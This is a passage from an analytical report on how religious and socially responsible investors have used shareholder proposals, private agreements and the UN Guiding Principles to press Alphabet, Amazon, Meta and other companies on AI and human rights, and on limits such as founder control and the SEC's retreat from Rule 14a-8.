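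All five requests concern reports or oversight. Members don't ask companies in them to end a contract or withdraw a product, although the UNGPs may call for either. This is partly because US rules let companies exclude proposals that interfere too closely in ordinary business. The requests still fall short of the Alliance's 2019 recommendations to B-Tech, which put results for people ahead of processes, because a company could publish all the reports without changing any customer relationship.

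### How much comes from B-Tech?

The UNGPs clearly influenced the investors' demands, but direct references to B-Tech are rare. The 2021 expectations, the draft on the EU AI Act and the 2025 submission all cite the UNGPs but not B-Tech. Altiorem's summary of the AI briefing also mentions the UNGPs but not B-Tech, though a short summary could easily omit it.

The clearest exception after 2019 is an article by the Alliance's director, Anita Dorett, and two of its members. Kuykendal, Gregory and Dorett (2022) wrote in *Increasing demand by investors for corporate accountability from tech companies* that B-Tech had "explicitly raised the issue of human rights risks in tech business models". They then discussed a proposal for an impact assessment of Meta's targeted advertising. B-Tech gave them UN support for treating the advertising business itself as the problem. But investors had already made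 such requests to Facebook and Alphabet, so the article doesn't show that the idea came from B-Tech.

The investors' wording also shows signs of B-Tech's influence. The Investor Alliance organized its 2022 submission to OHCHR around business models and "human rights due diligence and end-use", the first two of B-Tech's focus areas. In 2020 B-Tech wrote of business practices and design decisions that "create or exacerbate" human rights risks, and the investors used nearly the same phrase in 2021. The submission's headings are better evidence of influence than this phrase, because the Alliance had commented on those focus areas and was writing to the office that runs B-Tech. The phrase is common enough that the investors could have chosen it independently.

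Filers who needed technical support for their proposals often turned to sources outside the UN. The Palantir filers cite the Danish Institute for Human Rights for guidance on assessing digital products. Another Alphabet proposal concerns false information from generative AI. B-Tech's 2023 papers could have helped with this subject, but the filers instead cite lawsuits and a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which Google's Gemini repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time.

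Quoting the UNGPs rather than B-Tech's guidance may simply be good drafting. US rules limit a proposal to 500 words, which leaves little room for secondary guidance. Palantir has publicly accepted the UNGPs, so quoting them puts more pressure on it than quoting a guide it has never endorsed. Investors could still use B-Tech's questions to prepare for private meetings, where the questions would be more useful than in a proposal, but this would leave little public evidence.

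### Why investors argue from financial risk

Even the Palantir filers, who rely most on the UNGPs, add that poor due diligence creates material risk. Other filers hardly mention people. In one proposal at the chipmaker Nvidia, filers ask how military sales add to shareholder value "despite potential challenges such as lower margins". At Meta, filers call the use of chatbot conversations for advertising "perhaps the most salient issue" facing the company. "Salient" is the UN's word, but the filers support their claim with the share of Meta's revenue that comes from advertisements, which is an argument about material risk.

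Filers need the votes of shareholders who may have no interest in the UNGPs, and some of those shareholders face legal limits on what they can consider. According to the UN Working Group, 24 US states had adopted rules or policies against using environmental, social and governance criteria in investment by April 2024, while 14 had adopted measures in favour. Some of the rules against these criteria require investors to consider only certain financial factors. A public pension fund bound by such a rule could more safely support a report on Amazon's legal risks than one on its duties to Palestinians or migrants.

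The pressure grew in June 2025, when Texas passed a law that, in ICCR's view, restricts the advice investors can receive on how to vote, including advice that considers social or environmental risk. ICCR and two other organizations sued to stop the state from enforcing it. None of the filers of the five proposals explains the choice of wording, so the link between the wording and these laws is an inference.

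Many investors also believe the financial argument. In 2021 the signatories of the Alliance's expectations warned that technology companies faced growing legal, financial and reputational risks. One signatory, the Canadian organization SHARE, opens its *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by calling responsible AI a material issue for investors. B-Tech took a similar position in its investor briefing, quoting investors with over $5 trillion in assets who said that the most severe risks to human rights bring material risks to business.

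The financial argument works best when harm leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. It is weak when the victims are poor, few or unable to sue, and a company may respond by strengthening its legal defences without changing the product. Relying on a company's promises has a different weakness, because the company can withdraw them. Amazon could rewrite its Responsible AI Approach to fit its sales, and Alphabet's board has already deleted a commitment to oversee human rights. Both companies would still have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UNGPs, so filers have good reason to cite the principles even when their main argument is financial.

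## Have companies done what the investors asked, and what limits their influence?

Alphabet and Meta opposed every shareholder proposal on their 2026 ballots, and none of the AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon or Meta passed. ICCR members had more success in private negotiations, but the companies that agreed to disclose more about AI were mainly ones that use it rather than develop it.

### Votes on AI

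In May 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about its facial recognition software, Rekognition. One asked Amazon to stop selling the software to governments unless the board concluded, after consulting civil rights experts, that the software did not contribute to abuses. It received about 2% of the votes. The other asked for an independent study of the risks to privacy and civil rights, and received about 28%. Shareholders were much more willing to ask for information than to restrict a product, which may be one reason later filers have mostly requested reports.

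In a later vote at Alphabet, 14.29% supported a human rights impact assessment of its AI-driven advertising. Support for AI proposals has since been low, averaging 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026 across Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The proposals' subjects and filers changed over those years, so the averages don't prove that the same investors lost interest.

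The table shows six of the 2026 results. The last column estimates the vote without the founders' special shares, which carry ten votes each.

| Company | Request | In favour | Estimate without the special shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Give the audit committee formal oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on how it governs users' and cloud customers' data | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on false information from generative AI | 9.3% | 28.6% |
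| Alphabet | Report on the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Meta | Report on whether its human rights due diligence works in conflict zones | About 4% | 13.6% |
| Meta | Report on the data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |

The Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Alphabet doesn't publish results by type of share, so the analysis assumes that all 8.36 billion votes attached to the special shares followed the board's recommendations. The audit committee proposal received 461 million of 12.37 billion votes, or 11.5% of the 4.01 billion that remain when the special shares are excluded. *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, makes similar estimates for Meta. The 4% for Meta's due diligence proposal is calculated from those estimates and the published result of the vote on training data.

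Founder control therefore increased the margins of defeat, but the AI proposals would have lost without it. The two proposals on training data did best, and both came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. The Meta proposal on due diligence, which relied explicitly on the UNGPs, got less than half as much support from outside shareholders as those two. *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), by the US law firm Cooley, reports that across technology companies, social proposals averaged 13% support in 2026 and governance proposals 37%.

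Glass Lewis suggests that investors hesitate to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It adds that some may have worried about overloading Alphabet's audit committee. If so, those investors were judging one remedy, not whether Alphabet should protect people from its AI.

### Why the boards objected

The boards usually argued that they already did what the filers wanted. Alphabet said that its directors had enough technical knowledge and that it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. On false information, it pointed to its AI Principles and the governance based on them.

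In Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the board called each requested report unnecessary. It opposed the due diligence proposal, arguing that Meta's human rights policy follows the UNGPs and that the company had published a human rights report in each of the past four years. It also described how Meta ranks risks, a method similar to the one the UNGPs recommend.

The filer, Azzad Asset Management, wanted to know whether this process worked. In 2022, an outside review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine had found that the company appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression. Azzad complained that Meta had given too little evidence of progress on the review. Meta replied that it had published updates, most recently in December 2025. That reply doesn't answer Azzad's question, because it doesn't show whether Meta's actions reduced the harm, which a company is supposed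 to check in the third step of due diligence.

Meta gave a more specific answer to Mercy Investment Services, which led the proposal on using chatbot conversations to personalize advertising. The filers complained that people could not fully opt out, citing a 2025 assessment by Ranking Digital Rights. Meta said users could adjust the ads they saw, and that it did not use conversations about topics such as health, religion or sexual orientation to show them ads. These limits reduce the risk to privacy, but adjusting ads is not the same as stopping Meta from using the conversations.

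### Agreements without a vote

ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change* (2026) reports what happened to the 436 proposals its members filed in the 2026 season:

| Outcome | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Went to a vote | 256 |
| Excluded by the company on its own judgment | 97 |
| Withdrawn after an agreement | 58 |
| Withdrawn for other reasons | 15 |
| Awaiting a result | 10 |

Average support for the proposals was 27.4%, up from 20.2% the year before, and 18 won majorities. But governance proposals drove the increase, and one member, Chevedden Corporate Governance, filed most of them. Only six of the 58 agreements concerned human rights or workers' rights.

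Two agreements dealt with AI. Equifax, which sells consumer data to lenders, employers and landlords, agreed to disclose the risks and opportunities of its AI, including the effects on people. CVS Health, a US pharmacy and health insurance company, agreed to disclose more about AI and to take steps to ensure its board knows enough about AI and cybersecurity.

Eaton, a manufacturer with a growing defence business, made the agreement closest to human rights due diligence, though it is not specifically about AI. The company agreed to add language to its human rights policy on monitoring the end use of its defence systems, with the aim of keeping its products from becoming linked to abuses in conflict zones. This concerns the policy commitment and, if Eaton carries out the monitoring, the first and third steps of due diligence.

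Equifax's promise falls mainly under communication, the fourth step. Keeping it could reveal useful information about how AI affects people who are refused a loan or a flat, but ICCR doesn't mention a duty to assess each product or repair any harm. The CVS agreement is mostly about cybersecurity and directors' skills. Directors who understand AI may supervise due diligence better, but ICCR's summary doesn't mention any commitment by CVS to carry it out.

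### Did the investors change what companies do?

The Investor Alliance says its members' engagement helped bring about human rights policies and impact assessments at technology companies. This is plausible, since investors asked for both and some companies later produced them. But regulators, employees, journalists and campaigners were often asking for the same things, which makes it hard to tell how much the investors contributed.

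Amazon's case shows how hard it is to tell how much credit investors deserve for a company's decisions. In June 2020, a year after shareholders rejected proposals to limit Rekognition, Amazon suspended police use of the software, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. The proposals had helped publicize the problem, but Amazon acted during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, after years of criticism from researchers and civil rights groups.

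Alphabet's new committee is another doubtful case. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as the only time a shareholder proposal could be said to have influenced the company, even though Alphabet created the committee before the vote. A shareholder lawsuit over antitrust violations is the better explanation, because Alphabet had already promised a board committee on risk and compliance when it settled that lawsuit in 2025.

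Meta commissioned its review of Israel and Palestine after its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, recommended one. A platform might also now publish an assessment because of the law, even if no investor had requested one. The EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights every year since 2023.

Better evidence would come from comparing companies that the Alliance approached with similar companies it did not. If the first group adopted impact assessments sooner, while both faced the same laws and public criticism, investors would deserve some of the credit. The comparison would have to account for investors' tendency to choose companies already in trouble. Letters and board minutes could also show who first suggested a policy and whether its wording matched the investors' request, but companies rarely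 publish them.

Even if investors had clearly changed a company's policies, that would not show that people were safer. To show that, the company would have to publish results, such as how many customers it suspended for misuse or whether a biased system became fairer after the company fixed it.

### Founders' control

Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.8% at Meta, so they can defeat any shareholder proposal at their companies even if every other shareholder supports it. Glass Lewis notes that the founders own less than 20% of the economic value of each company. Palantir's three founders have a similar arrangement that gives them just under half of the votes.

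Two ICCR members, NorthStar Asset Management and Mercy Investment Services, asked Alphabet to give every share one vote. Their proposal won 31.1% of the vote in 2026, and an estimated 95.9% when the shares that carry extra votes are excluded. Meta's board defends its own share structure as a way to focus on the long term. Neither company can change its structure unless the founders vote to give up their own control.

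Founder control can also keep a subject off future ballots. Under the current federal rule, a company may exclude a proposal for about three years if the same subject received less than 5% of the vote the first time. The proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet received 3.7%, although its estimated support among shareholders other than the founders was above 10%.

Investors cannot credibly threaten to win a shareholder vote at these companies, but they can still embarrass a founder, inform regulators or persuade managers in private.

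### The SEC's withdrawal

Under federal Rule 14a-8, companies must include qualifying shareholder proposals in their voting materials. SEC staff stopped reviewing most exclusions of proposals in November 2025 and stopped reviewing any on 14 August 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals*).

Exclusions did not surge overall. Hunter cites a count by the law firm Freshfields in which 66% of known proposals reached the ballot by mid-June 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. ICCR's 97 exclusions are also a poor measure of the change, because SEC staff might have allowed some of them under the old system.

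At Amazon, however, the change seems to have mattered. According to Glass Lewis, the company tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. Amazon tried to exclude seven in 2026, and none of those went to a vote.

Hunter reports that shareholders filed six federal lawsuits after the SEC's first withdrawal, and that five ended well for them. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC, which puts small religious orders and charities at a disadvantage.

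On 16 September 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed going further and abolishing Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. If the rule is abolished, state law and each company's own rules would determine whether shareholders could put proposals on the ballot. No US state currently requires boards to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

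The SEC also wants to end the notices that shareholders file when they publicly urge others to vote a certain way. ICCR members use these notices to explain their proposals, so the members could lose both their place on the ballot and an official channel for campaigning.

The rule was still in force at the start of December 2026. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026), a shareholder advocate who opposes the plan to repeal it, says public comments closed on 20 November and a final vote could come before the 2027 season. McRitchie criticizes the SEC for estimating savings of $39.6 million a year without putting a dollar value on the rule's benefits. Opponents could also sue, and experts cited in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) said litigation might pause the repeal.

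If the SEC succeeds, investors could still meet with companies, vote against directors and, where state law allows, propose binding changes to company rules. But they would have less to offer in a negotiation. Equifax and CVS Health, for example, reached agreements with shareholders who could withdraw a proposal in return.

### Developers beyond shareholders' reach

ICCR members can't file a proposal at a private AI developer whose shares they don't own, but they can try to reach it through its listed investors. Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, for example, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. A shareholder could ask any of these companies how it uses its influence over the developer, though that influence may be small.

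Investors may still have little influence after an AI company lists on the stock market. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 with a structure that leaves public shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported that month. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

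This structure could protect safety work from shareholders who want quick profits, but it would equally protect the company from those who want stronger human rights due diligence. ICCR members could not outvote the trustees or founders, so they would have to persuade them.

### Criticisms of the UN standard

Some of the investors' difficulties come from the UNGPs themselves. Human Rights Watch objected in 2011 that the Human Rights Council had accepted a world in which companies are encouraged, but not obliged, to respect human rights.

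Supporters reply that governments can turn the principles into law, and some have. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out due diligence plans. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, including its map of risks. B-Tech's UNGPs Compass could help lawmakers write similar rules for technology.

The EU went further with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024, then weakened it through changes agreed in December 2025. Under the changes, the directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in annual turnover in the EU. This would include the largest US technology companies but exclude many smaller AI developers. Companies must comply from July 2029. The changes also removed a common EU rule on when victims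 could sue, leaving that to national law.

Another objection is that due diligence rewards process over results. Ingrid Landau, a legal scholar, warned in 2019 of "cosmetic compliance", in which companies build procedures that look good and change little. The La Poste ruling doesn't resolve this concern, since a company can write a better map of its risks without changing what it does. Investors may add to the problem when they ask for another report.

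The tracking and remedy requirements in the UNGPs should guard against this, but the principles set no numerical targets and assign no outside body to check compliance. Investors could partly make up for these gaps by asking for results, such as interview rates before and after a developer repairs a hiring model.

Companies can also deny responsibility for what customers do. A blanket denial is inconsistent with the UNGPs, but the test for contributing to harm is open to interpretation, and a company usually applies it to itself. Government offices that hear complaints under the OECD guidelines provide one outside check. In 2015 the British office found that Gamma International, a surveillance software company, lacked policies and due diligence to protect against abuse of its products. The office could not confirm the allegation that Gamma had supplied the software used against activists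 in Bahrain, and it had no power to punish the company.

The EU directive gives investors limited support on how customers use AI, because its downstream coverage is mainly of the distribution, transport and storage of products. A developer could therefore comply with it without investigating a police force that uses its model to track protesters. Under the UNGPs, the developer should investigate, but investors who asked it to would be asking for more than the law requires.
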